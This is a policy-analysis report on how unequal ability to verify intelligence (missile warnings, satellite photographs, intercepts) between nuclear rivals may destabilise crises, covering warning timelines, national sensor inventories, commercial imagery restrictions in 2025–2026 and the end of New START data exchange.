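# Unequal Ability to Verify Intelligence as a Source of Instability in Nuclear Crises

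## Crisis stability and early warning

Verification asymmetry is a marked difference between two rival states in their ability to establish, in the time a crisis allows, whether a piece of intelligence is genuine and what it shows. The intelligence may be satellite data indicating a missile launch, a photograph of a weapons site or a recording of a general giving an order. Some governments can check such an item against other sensors and archives within minutes, while others have one source, or none of their own, and must either trust the item or ignore it. Between nuclear rivals, trusting a false item or ignoring a genuine one could be catastrophic. This report examines the argument that the inequality itself makes escalation more likely. The argument draws on separate literatures, the oldest of which is the Cold War theory of surprise attack.

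Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having them. A near-nuclear state has none, but other governments think it could build them soon or suspect it of trying. Iran is the clearest current example. It enriched uranium to 60 percent, a short technical step from the roughly 90 percent that weapon designers prefer, while denying that it wanted a bomb. It has since fought Israel in June 2025 and the United States and Israel together in 2026. Japan also qualifies because it has tonnes of separated plutonium and the industry to use it, though few suspect it of seeking a weapon. Governments usually have days or weeks to respond to a report about a laboratory, but only minutes to respond to a missile warning.

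### Stability and the ways it fails

Strategic stability is a relationship in which nuclear rivals gain nothing by striking first and, in most usages, feel no pressure to keep building weapons for fear of falling behind. Crisis stability is the narrower condition in which neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first during a crisis. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) quote the economist Thomas Schelling's physical test in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*: the balance is stable only when neither side, "in striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back". When both sides pass this test, they are in mutual assured destruction, and a leader who receives a doubtful warning can wait without losing the ability to retaliate. Fast verification therefore matters most to a state that doubts it could retaliate after an attack.

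In 1965 Glenn Snyder proposed a "stability-instability paradox", in which rivals who feel safe from all-out war fight more freely below that level. *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, an article on crises in the digital era, argues that such fighting may no longer stay separate from all-out war, partly because a convincing forgery could push leaders to act hastily before anyone exposes it.

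Escalation is deliberate when a government intends to raise the level of a conflict and does so. It is inadvertent when someone acts deliberately but does not expect the act to escalate the conflict. Horowitz and colleagues give the example of a state that unknowingly crosses a rival's red line. Escalation is accidental when nobody chose the act, because a machine failed, an operator erred or a unit slipped out of control. There is no known accidental war. A launch in response to a false alarm has features of both inadvertent and accidental escalation, since the equipment fails by accident but the leader orders the launch deliberately, believing that war has already begun. "Inadvertent" is the better label because the leader does not expect the launch to start the war.

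### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) is the classic account of how two sides that want peace might still attack each other. It was written for the RAND Corporation, a defense research institute, and became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). In its example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder can work this out, and now has a reason to shoot first too. The burglar can work that out as well, and each further round of this reasoning appears to add a motive, until both have grounds to fire though neither wants to.

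Schelling used a small game to test whether rational players would fall into this spiral. Peace is worth 1 to each side, simultaneous attack is worth 0, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, and suffering one is worth −*h*. Each side has some probability *P* of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, a mistake or a hidden preference for war. Suppose both sides know these numbers. If *P* is the rival's probability, the expected value of holding back is (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, and the expected value of attacking is (1 − *P*)*h*. Holding back is better as long as *P* is less than 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5 and the rival's *P* is 0.2, holding back is worth 0.7 and attacking is worth 0.4.

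So the spiral does not arise. If both probabilities lie below the limit, each side can see that the other has no reason to pre-empt, so mutual fear gives neither a further reason to attack. If either probability exceeds the limit, both sides attack, however reliable the safer side is, because the safer side must forestall the more dangerous one, which knows this. The limit depends on how much a surprise attack can achieve. Where both sides have forces that would survive a first strike, *h* is close to zero or below it, and only a near-certain attack would justify pre-emption.

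Imperfect warning systems can create a spiral of mutual fear. A system can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and for a given budget, reducing one error makes the other more likely. Schelling wrote *R* for the probability that the system identifies a real attack and *B* for the probability that a false alarm provokes an attack on the rival, with *B* rising as *R* rises. A side that becomes more afraid will act on less evidence, which raises its *B*. The rival then has more to fear and lowers its own threshold for attacking. Whether this process settles depends on how strongly each side reacts. If each raises its *B* by half of any rise in the other's, an initial rise in one side's *B* ends up about a third larger. If each reacts by nine-tenths, the initial rise grows more than fivefold, and if each matches the other in full, the increases never settle.

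Even when the two sides' reactions to each other settle, both are worse off than if both had been slower to react. Schelling saw little hope of a treaty on thresholds, because neither side can observe what evidence the other will require before reacting in a crisis. He thought it more practical to improve the warning systems, and suggested that the richer side might pay for the other's. He also thought some improvements would backfire because their owner would be tempted to accept more false alarms.

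This model shows only that the mechanism is coherent. Schelling also saw that the danger could restrain governments. If every crisis raises the chance of a war that nobody chose, a government that knows this has a reason not to start a crisis.

### From satellite to president

How much evidence a leader can demand depends on how much time there is to decide. The best-documented scenario is a Russian missile fired at American territory, because the United States has released more about its procedures than most nuclear states.

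Infrared satellites are the first to detect a missile launch, picking up the heat of the rocket's exhaust during the boost phase. Detection comes within minutes of liftoff, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026) in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of fast launch, told the NZ Herald that it would take less than one minute.

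Operators then have to decide what they are looking at. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes a 2011 rulebook from US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces. The rulebook splits the job into detection (picking an event out of background noise such as aurora or solar glare), discrimination (working out from its direction and location whether it threatens anyone) and notification (passing the result to command centers). According to the rulebook, no adjustment can eliminate anomalous reports. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's command center opens a conference call with NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), these calls were routine for foreign launches, and the NORAD director quickly told the others whether the missile was a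 threat. Most events ended there, and only six in the Cold War figures Hayes cites went as far as a threat assessment conference.

Ground radars can detect a missile next, once it has climbed above their horizon. The first American missile-warning radars, built in the early 1960s, gave about fifteen minutes' notice (National Security Archive, 2019). A missile from Russia takes around thirty minutes to arrive, so it would have been about halfway to its target before a radar could confirm it.

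If the warning still stands, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary and senior commanders, hears an assessment and a list of options, and gives an identifying code before any order. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten minutes for the president's part, and Blair told The Japan Times (2017) that it would be ten at most. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, estimates "at best 2-3 minutes". The estimates seem to differ mostly in what they include. According to a 1975 RAND report published by the National Security Archive, Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. If an incoming missile flies for thirty minutes, radars detect it after fifteen, and the Minuteman missiles need seven to get away, eight minutes remain for the radar assessment, the briefing and the decision.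 These figures are old, but ballistic missiles are no slower today.

Launching from a submarine close to the American coast cuts a missile's flight time to about fifteen minutes. Subtracting the same seven minutes leaves about eight for everything from the first infrared report onward.

India and Pakistan would have less time to respond. The unpowered flight of a missile on its most efficient path lasts roughly √(2*d*/*g*) seconds for ranges of a few hundred kilometers, where *d* is the distance and *g* the acceleration of gravity. New Delhi and Islamabad are about 690 kilometers apart, so a missile between them would coast for a little over six minutes after its engine burned for a minute or so. The whole flight would take about as long as a Minuteman needs to get clear after the launch order.

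Short flights also change what warning officers do. For short-range missiles aimed at forces in the field, Hayes found that Strategic Command puts speed before certainty and openly accepts more false reports, a policy it calls "assured" warning. For an attack on North America, the same rulebook requires "unambiguous" information. Flight time therefore determines how Strategic Command makes Schelling's trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. A false report that sends soldiers to a shelter does little harm, but the choice would look very different if the same report could trigger a nuclear launch.

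### Launch on warning and independent confirmation

Only a government that wants to launch its nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before the warheads land has to decide within the warning time. This is called launch on warning. American officials also use the term launch under attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War, but Blair found that in practice commanders interpreted launch under attack more strictly and would hold fire until they had confirmation. The alternative to launching before impact is to absorb the attack and retaliate with the weapons that survive, typically those on submarines at sea.

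Supporters of launch on warning argue that it makes an attack on missile silos pointless, since the silos may be empty when the warheads arrive. Harold Brown made this argument in 1970 and later, as defense secretary, backed putting launch under attack into the war plan. William Odom, a White House aide, disagreed, writing in 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough". Paul Nitze, another veteran official, thought a policy of launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Planners had recognized part of the difficulty two decades earlier, which is that a ballistic missile, unlike a bomber, cannot be called back. The Reagan administration declined to rely irrevocably on launch on warning but left Soviet planners unsure whether the United States would use it. The record on Russia is thinner, though the National Security Archive considers Vladimir Putin's remarks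 of October 2018 strong evidence of a similar posture.

Defenders of the option reply that a president is never obliged to use it, and that nobody would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack today. The first point is true but limited. The second is weaker during a war or severe crisis, when an attack is no longer implausible. Policy may also be shifting. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), the official leading a current US strategy review wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation, the aim of destroying an enemy's nuclear forces to reduce the harm they can do. Fast launch has served that aim because it gets missiles to their targets before the targets move or fire.

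The main safeguard against false alarms is independent confirmation, or checking a warning against a second sensor that works on a different physical principle. American manuals call this dual phenomenology. An infrared satellite detects heat and a radar detects reflected radio waves, so sunlight on clouds, which misled a Soviet satellite system in 1983, should not produce a matching radar track. If each sensor gave a false report in one hour out of a thousand, and the causes had nothing in common, both would do so in the same hour only once in a million. But a fault in the computers that combine the two data streams could make both sensors appear to report a launch. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes a proposal to have AI compare a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, which would improve the satellite's report but would not provide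 independent confirmation.

Confirming a warning takes time, and rivals do not have equal amounts of it. The physicist Theodore Postol estimated that Russian leaders would have seven to eight minutes of radar warning of submarine-launched missiles, between a quarter and a third of the time available to American leaders, and he attributed the gap to shortfalls in Russia's satellites (Postol 2022). A leader with so little time who was determined to launch before impact would have to act on the first report. The leader with more time could wait for a second sensor, knowing that the rival could not. In Schelling's simple game, the side with less reliable warning is dangerous enough by itself, and its opponent's better warning neither creates nor removes the danger. Real crises have more moves than that game, and the better-informed side can reassure, threaten or exploit its rival. The game therefore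 leaves open what changes when only one side can check a warning in time.

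## What verification capacity is and which states have it

Verification capacity is a government's ability to determine whether a piece of intelligence is genuine and what it shows, before its leader has to decide how to respond. Authentication alone is insufficient because a government can badly misread a genuine photograph. Checking a warning also takes more than a second sensor. Someone has to know what the sensor normally reports, recognize a fault or a forgery, and get an answer to the leader in time. A laboratory that takes three weeks to expose a forgery adds nothing to its government's capacity in a crisis that lasts three days.

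The closest idea in the literature is warning confidence. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the benefits that new commercial technology could bring. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts for NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. It grew out of a worry that keeping a human in charge of launch decisions may not be enough if technology undermines the information that person relies on. Warning confidence usually concerns only missile attack, but verification capacity also covers the photographs, recordings and intercepted messages that shape a crisis before any launch.

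### Authentication, attribution and treaty monitoring

Authentication means establishing that an item is what it purports to be and that nobody has altered it. Attribution means establishing who carried out an act. A government can do one without the other. On June 1, 2025, as Shaw and colleagues recount, Ukraine's security service attacked five Russian air bases with drones launched from civilian trucks parked nearby, and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. Russian officers could see the burning aircraft for themselves, so authentication was easy. But the drones took off inside Russia, leaving no foreign launch site to identify the attacker, and attribution relied largely on Kyiv's prompt claim of responsibility. Submarines pose the same difficulty in a more dangerous form. An infrared satellite can accurately locate where a missile rose from the ocean without revealing whose submarine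 launched it.

Treaty monitoring is the slower process of checking whether a state keeps its commitments. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) describe how inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) periodically visit declared sites, install seals and cameras, and review operating records. Advanced states add data from their national technical means, the satellites, seismic stations and other sensors they use to watch rivals. The inspected state has agreed to this monitoring and inspectors have months to do it, whereas in a crisis the rival has agreed to nothing and an answer may be needed within minutes. Monitoring can fail even with time and consent. The IAEA largely missed Iraq's clandestine program until 1991, and Allison and Herzog note that the last stage, assembling a deliverable weapon, can take place in small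 laboratories that outsiders can hardly observe.

The two activities share equipment, because a satellite that counts missile silos for a treaty can also check a suspicious photograph, but a state can be good at one and poor at the other. Allison and Herzog's index compares a state hiding a secret weapons program with everyone looking for it, by subtracting the world's ability to detect the program from the proliferator's ability to hide it. Detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20, values they chose to reflect a consensus that the detectors are ahead, and did not measure. Verification asymmetry is the gap between two rivals looking at the same item. It could grow even while detection improved everywhere, if one rival improved much faster.

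### The parts of capacity

Verification capacity depends on sensors, archives of past readings, forensic tools, analysts, time, and a way to get findings to the leader. A state without sensors can only inspect what others choose to give it. Infrared satellites and radars detect missile launches, antennas intercept communications, and seismic stations, including those of the international test-ban monitoring network, record explosions. For imagery, the type of satellite matters as much as the number. Optical satellites take the sharpest images but need daylight and a clear sky. Synthetic aperture radar satellites build images from radio echoes, so they work at night and through cloud.

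Resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers, limits what anyone can conclude from an image. A missile truck 20 meters long and 3 meters wide fills roughly 670 pixels in a 30-centimeter image, about the sharpest that companies commonly sell. In a 2.5-meter image it fills about ten. The European Union's free Sentinel-2 satellites have a best resolution of 10 meters, so the truck covers less ground than a single pixel. Sentinel-2 can show that a building is gone, but not whether a truck in a clearing carries a missile.

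An archive lets analysts compare a new reading with old ones. It is the hardest part to acquire quickly, because a state can't go back and collect images it didn't take at the time. Analysts use forensic tools to check whether an item is internally consistent, including whether the shadows fit the sun's position at the stated hour, whether compression traces are even across the file, and whether the satellite named in the file was overhead at that minute. Forensic tools also include software for detecting AI-generated images.

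Analysts choose which of these tests to run and decide what the results mean. AI can help them, though the benefit depends on the task. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a February 2026 roundtable whose participants thought AI could improve the processing of surveillance data. They also thought that using it to combine data from early-warning sites might raise the risk of accidental error.

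Commercial operators have sharply cut the time they take to deliver satellite images. Werner (2026), in *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes*, describes a January demonstration by Vantor, the American company formerly called Maxar. A satellite photographed the venue of a company sales meeting, and the 30-centimeter image reached the customer portal 13 minutes later. That time does not include the wait for a satellite to pass overhead. A state that owns one imaging satellite, passing over a given spot every two days, will wait a day on average before it can take the picture.

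Verification capacity includes a route for findings to reach the leader, which is its least technical part and perhaps the easiest to neglect. In the United States, findings go through NORAD and Strategic Command to an emergency conference with the president. Elsewhere, a sound finding may have to pass through commanders who distrust the service that produced it, or aides who are reluctant to give the leader news that contradicts an earlier briefing.

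All six of these parts must work for a correct answer to reach the leader in time, so a modest weakness in each adds up to a large one overall. If each part works 90 percent of the time and failures are independent, the leader gets a correct answer in time only 53 percent of the time. If each of a rival's parts works 99 percent of the time, its leader gets one 94 percent of the time. Real failures are not independent, and nobody has measured these rates for any government, but the arithmetic shows why buying one excellent satellite may change little.

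### A photograph of dispersed launchers

Suppose that two nuclear-armed neighbors are in a crisis, and a friendly intelligence service gives one of them a satellite photograph showing the other's mobile missile launchers out of their garrison and spread through a forest. A well-equipped government would first check the file. The orbits of commercial satellites are public, so if the photograph purports to come from one of them, an analyst can work out in minutes whether that satellite could have taken it. Shadows give a second estimate of the time of day. The government would also order its own satellites to image the forest, preferably with radar as well as cameras, because a cheap decoy that looks right from above may give the wrong radar echo. Fooling these satellites is much harder than altering a file, because a forger would have to put vehicles where the satellites will find them.

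Verifying the photograph establishes that the launchers are there, but not whether the rival is about to fire them. Judging that depends more on an archive of past images than on sensors. Suppose that before the photograph arrived, analysts put the chance that the rival was preparing to strike at 5 percent, and that a state preparing to strike would certainly disperse its launchers. If the launchers leave garrison on only 5 percent of ordinary days, the photograph raises the chance of an impending strike to 51 percent. If they are out training on 40 percent of ordinary days, it raises the chance only to about 12 percent. A government with years of images knows how often the launchers go out. One that has just acquired its first satellite has to guess, and its estimate of the chance of a strike may be four times as high after seeing the same genuine photograph.

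Even a good archive mostly shows peacetime, whereas in a crisis launchers also disperse because their owner fears a first strike. An analyst who has watched several earlier crises can allow for this.

A government with a single satellite would probably have to wait a day, or longer under cloud, to check a photograph of a missile launcher. Until then, it would have to rely on the service that supplied the photograph. Governments can usually spare a day to check such photographs, so commercial imagery can help considerably, although it is no use for checking a report of a missile already in flight.

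### An intercepted order

An intercepted order gives analysts less to work with than a satellite image, because another satellite can photograph the same site but nobody can intercept the same conversation again. If a government's own antennas pick up a rival general telling a missile brigade to prepare to fire, analysts can check whether the frequency, encryption and call signs fit the military network that carried the order. If the recording comes from an informant or appears online, they can judge only the voice and the words.

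Analysts check an intercepted order against earlier recordings. Those who have listened to the same general for years know the phrases the general uses and how the brigade normally acknowledges an order. They also know whether exercises use identical wording, which is often the key question because militaries rehearse the orders they would give in war. Few governments have enough people who speak the rival's language and understand its military jargon to do this at any hour.

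Attribution also includes whether the political leadership knew of an order. No test on a recording can settle that, even if the voice is the general's and the order is real. The most useful check is physical evidence of preparation. A brigade that is really preparing to fire has to move crews, fuel or warheads, so analysts would look for this in satellite images and in the volume of radio traffic. Verifying an intercept therefore depends heavily on imaging satellites, and a state with weak satellite imagery will also be weak at verifying intercepts.

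Allies can mislead a government without meaning to. If two friendly services report the same order, the government may take this as confirmation even though both reports come from one intercept. Missile warnings need independent confirmation for the same reason, but a common source is much harder to spot in intelligence reports.

### Who has what

Governments publish little about their sensors and almost nothing about their archives or analysts, so any public inventory counts equipment rather than capacity. The table below gives the date of the latest launch, agreement or report behind each entry. "None known" means that no such system is publicly known. The information on Pakistan's imaging satellites comes from *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026), an essay in The Space Review. Part of the Iranian entry comes from *Blind Spots* (2026), a Columbia Journalism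 Review article about wartime limits on satellite pictures.

| State | Warning satellites | Warning radars | Imaging satellites | Dependence on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Six infrared satellites launched to high orbit, 2011–2022; low-orbit tracking satellites since 2023; number working unpublished | Alaska, California, Massachusetts, North Dakota, Greenland, Britain (2025) | Large classified fleet, size unpublished; strong influence over American companies (2026) | Denmark, Britain and Australia host radars or ground stations (2025) |
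| Russia | Six Tundra satellites launched 2015–2022; number working unknown | Voronezh radars around its borders; Ukrainian drones hit one in May 2024 | Small optical and radar fleet; a radar satellite launched November 2024; number working unknown | Little known; one radar site in Belarus (2025) |
| China | Huoyan-1 infrared satellites; number unpublished (2025) | Several large phased-array radars; coverage unpublished (2025) | More than 500 satellites able to gather intelligence, by a US count (2025) | Russian help with its warning system, announced 2019; present extent unknown |
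| France | None in service; two test satellites flew 2009–2011 | No long-range network in service; joint project with Germany agreed October 2025 | Three CSO optical satellites, the latest launched March 2025 | United States for missile warning (2025) |
| Britain | None known (2025) | Fylingdales, which is part of the American network (2025) | Tyche, launched August 2024 | United States for satellite warning and much imagery (2025) |
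| India | None known (2025) | Tracking radars for missile defense, adapted from an Israeli design; coverage unpublished (2025) | Optical and radar satellites; lost a new one in a failed launch, May 2025 | Buys foreign commercial imagery; extent unpublished (2025) |
| Pakistan | None known (2025) | Air-defense radars; no missile-warning network known (2025) | Five launched January 2025–April 2026 (Kelevitch) | China launched all five (Kelevitch) |
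| Israel | None known (2025) | Green Pine radars; an American-run radar in the Negev since 2008 | Ofek series; a radar satellite launched September 2025 | United States for infrared launch warnings (2025) |
| North Korea | None known (2025) | Air-defense radars; no missile-warning network known (2025) | One satellite, launched November 2023; image quality unknown | Russian help with its space program; extent unknown (2025) |
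| Iran (near-nuclear) | None known (2025) | Its own and Russian-made radars; damage from the 2025 and 2026 strikes unknown | Small satellites of its own, and one bought from a Chinese company in 2024 (CJR) | Chinese and, reportedly, Russian imagery (2026) |

Only the United States, Russia and, recently, China appear able to confirm a missile launch with both their own satellites and their own ground radars. The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, says that China's Huoyan-1 satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes, after which ground radars can probably corroborate it. If that is right, Chinese leaders would have well over twenty minutes left of a thirty-minute flight. Postol estimates that Russian leaders have far less time than American leaders,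 and doubts about how many of Russia's Tundra satellites still work support that estimate.

France and Britain depend on the United States for satellite warning of missile launches, so their capacity is low on this measure. This harms them less than it would harm other states because each keeps at least one missile submarine at sea and can wait until after the warheads land to decide how to respond.

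The largest gaps are between the United States and North Korea, and between Iran and the two countries that have been bombing it, the United States and Israel. American officials can check a report about a North Korean launcher against several kinds of satellite and decades of images. North Korea has one imaging satellite, of unknown quality, for checking reports about American forces, and no known satellite that could confirm a missile launch. Israel owns far fewer sensors than the United States, but American warning data makes up much of the difference. Iran has no partner known to supply anything comparable.

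Neither India nor Pakistan has a known warning satellite, and missile flights between them are very short. In missile warning, their shared lack of capacity matters more than any inequality between them. In satellite imagery they have been unequal, but the gap is narrowing. Kelevitch lists Pakistan's first domestically built optical satellite in January 2025, a radar satellite that July, one in October that records many narrow bands of light, and two more optical satellites in February and April 2026. India has operated imaging satellites since 1988, and its advantage now lies largely in its archive. Pakistan will need years to accumulate the pictures that show what an ordinary week at an Indian missile base looks like.

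War can quickly shrink a state's stock of sensors. Washington Post reporters used satellite images, described by CJR, to establish that Iranian strikes in 2026 damaged American radars in the Gulf region that help warn of incoming attacks. Ukrainian drones reached a Russian warning radar in 2024. In both cases, the country that lost equipment was fighting with conventional weapons and may not have thought of the radars as part of a nuclear balance.

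### Borrowed capacity

Smaller states do much of their verification with satellites they don't own. They receive images from allies, buy them from companies or download them from public programs. These options are cheaper than launching a fleet of satellites, but they let another government decide who gets access.

In March 2025, Ukraine lost access for about a week to commercial satellite images it was using to follow Russian troops. President Trump's administration had suspended intelligence sharing with Kyiv, and Maxar then disabled Ukrainian accounts in the Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery program, through which the US government supplies commercial images. DW's *US company Maxar blocks Ukrainian access to satellite imagery* (2025) reported Maxar's explanation that the government had made the decision. Users were told only that their accounts were blocked "due to an administrative request",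 according to Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data*. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the program, confirmed the suspension. Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery* reported that access was back by March 12, after American and Ukrainian officials met in Jeddah. The government that cut off access was friendly to Ukraine but wanted political concessions.

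The 2026 limits on Middle East imagery lasted much longer and affected many more users. American and Israeli strikes on Iran began on February 28. On March 6 Planet Labs, a California company whose more than two hundred satellites can photograph most of the world's land every day, began delaying new images of the Gulf by four days. It soon raised the delay to two weeks (Arana 2026, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*) and extended it to all of Iran. On April 4 it said it would withhold images of the region indefinitely. Planet said the US government had asked every provider to do so (Shakil 2026). Vantor was already restricting access, but attributed this to its own policies and told CJR that it had received no explicit request.

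Since 1992 every American satellite operator has needed a federal license, which lets the government make the company withhold images on national security grounds. The government has never formally used this power, called shutter control. In October 2001 the Pentagon instead bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution. In 2026 companies restricted Middle East imagery at the government's request, without an order, perhaps because the government is their largest customer, as Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) notes.

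The restrictions then spread to free European satellite data. On May 26 the United States asked the European Union to delay images from Sentinel-1, a radar mission, and Sentinel-2. The EU agreed in a decision dated July 13, which Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) described as covering the Gulf. Geoawesome gives a narrower area, part of the Sea of Oman, and a delay of 24 hours after collection. That delay hardly matters to a treaty monitor, who might not look at the images for weeks, but it makes them useless to a government trying to find out whether a rival's launchers have moved in the past few hours.

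By then Planet had started to reverse course. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that the company was restoring its Middle East service, but in November Militarnyi still described access as only partly restored and said that restrictions had lasted for much of the year. The restrictions had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, far from most of the American troops they were meant to protect. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that lists the monitoring of Iran's nuclear program among the work that suffered.

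The official reason was that Iran might use the images to target American forces. That is a serious concern, but it justifies a short ban better than an indefinite one. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay already "solves the targeting problem". That seems right for mobile targets but not for fixed buildings. As of May, CJR had also found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American vendor, and Iran had other suppliers. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for providing it with imagery, and the headline of SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) suggests that Russia was another source. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered the kinds of images that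 American companies had stopped selling. The ban seems to have deprived journalists, aid groups and uninvolved governments of more than it deprived Iran.

In the same months, Iranian state-affiliated media published 128 satellite images of strikes on American bases, and the Washington Post tried to verify them without recent high-resolution data. Its reporters compared them with older high-resolution Planet images and recent but lower-resolution Sentinel-2 images. They checked 109 of the 128 against Sentinel-2, according to Kelevitch, and the comparison suggested that the Iranian images were genuine. They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 sites. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said that recent Planet images would have given them full confidence. The Post published its findings in May, more than two months after the war began. The reporters could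 authenticate images with partial data from others, but much too slowly for a government that had to act on them the same day.

Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, says the critical window is 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the two sides are still giving competing accounts. Even Planet's first hold, which lasted four days, was longer than that.

Governments have responded by trying to own more satellites, though Kelevitch doubts that this makes them much more independent. The United Arab Emirates now controls five radar satellites with 25-centimeter resolution, and Washington cannot switch them off. But it made them in partnership with ICEYE, a Finnish company, and Finland applies EU export controls. French and Italian companies supplied Turkey's sharpest satellite. Pakistan builds its own satellites but has relied on Chinese rockets for every launch. Kelevitch concludes that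 the region has replaced dependence on one supplier with dependence on others. That may be too harsh, because a supplier who can refuse the next satellite has less power in a crisis than one who can cut off data overnight. On this view, the worst dependence is on someone else's daily decision to share data, and Israel, Britain and France depend on the United States in this way for satellite warning of missiles. No public record shows the United States withholding that warning from any of the three.

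### The end of New START data exchange

The United States and Russia also used to help verify each other's intelligence by sharing information about their forces. New START, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and required both to report on their forces in detail. According to Edward Ifft's *Life without the New START Treaty* (European Leadership Network, 2026), the two governments exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year, some of them almost daily, and a complete set of data every six months. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* reports that each side listed the number of warheads on individual missiles. Inspectors could pick a missile at short notice and count its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. The sides also exchanged telemetry, the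 data that a missile transmits during a test flight.

The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, but most of this had stopped earlier. The COVID-19 pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry. The United States then withheld its own, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts. Russia said at the time that it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Expiry therefore changed the two states' legal obligations more than the information they exchanged day to day. It removed the warhead limits, the obligation to restart the exchange, and the ban on interfering with the other side's national technical means.

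Satellites can replace part of what inspections provided. Ifft considers them effective at monitoring silos, submarines and heavy bombers. They cannot show what is inside a missile's nose cone, however, and he judges that the ability to monitor deployed warheads is deteriorating without inspections. The State Department's 2024 compliance report, written during the suspension, concluded that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit and might have exceeded it by a small number. The Federation of American Scientists attributes that judgment to national technical means. This suggests that enough precision remains to judge an arms race, where a few dozen warheads make little difference.

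In a crisis, the notifications would have been more useful than the counts. When Moscow had reported that it was moving a bomber or taking a missile out of its silo, an American analyst who saw this in a photograph already had an explanation to test. The exchange also gave each side an archive of the other's reports. Both sides have lost those documents and now have to rely on their own images, but the effects are probably unequal. The United States has a larger fleet of military satellites and a domestic industry that photographs most of the world's land every day, while Russia has few imaging satellites. The Federation of American Scientists expects planners in both countries to rely more on worst-case assumptions. If so, the side with fewer images will have to make more of those assumptions.

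## The argument that unequal capacity makes crises unstable

The case that unequal verification capacity makes nuclear crises more dangerous needs five premises:

1. False or forged signals reach leaders during crises.
2. The weaker state cannot clear them in the time available.
3. An uncleared alarm makes escalation more attractive.
4. The stronger state's knowledge does not reach the weaker state, or the weaker state does not believe it.
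5. The inequality adds danger beyond what the weaker state's low capacity would cause by itself.

Risk analysts, strategists and bargaining theorists each defend one or two of these premises, usually without mentioning the rest. If only the first four hold, it follows that poor warning is dangerous, which hardly anyone disputes. Inequality itself matters only if the fifth premise, which has been tested least, also holds.

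### False signals reach leaders

The best public figures on false alarms are American and date from 1977 to 1983. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses these counts, which came from NORAD. A report from a single sensor system set off between 43 and 255 conference calls a year, an average of about one every two and a half days. NORAD stopped releasing the counts in the mid-1980s.

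Forgery could add to these alarms. Amy Zegart, in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), imagines a fake video in which a foreign leader discusses a secret nuclear program with close aides. The leader denies everything, but some viewers still believe the video. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that synthetic media weakens the shared facts that crisis communication relies on, though they think the size of the effect depends partly on whether verification technology keeps pace.

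No false signal has yet caused a nuclear war, but that is weak evidence that the risk is low. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war are statistically compatible with an annual risk as high as 8 percent. The counts of false alarms also come from one of the best-equipped states, so they don't show how often a poorly equipped state receives an alarm it cannot explain. Podvig (2025) found almost no documents on Soviet and Russian nuclear accidents, but thinks memoirs and interviews have probably revealed the most serious incidents. He ranks false alarms among the most dangerous incidents, and considers them more dangerous in a crisis, when the world has had the least experience of them.

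### The weaker state runs out of time

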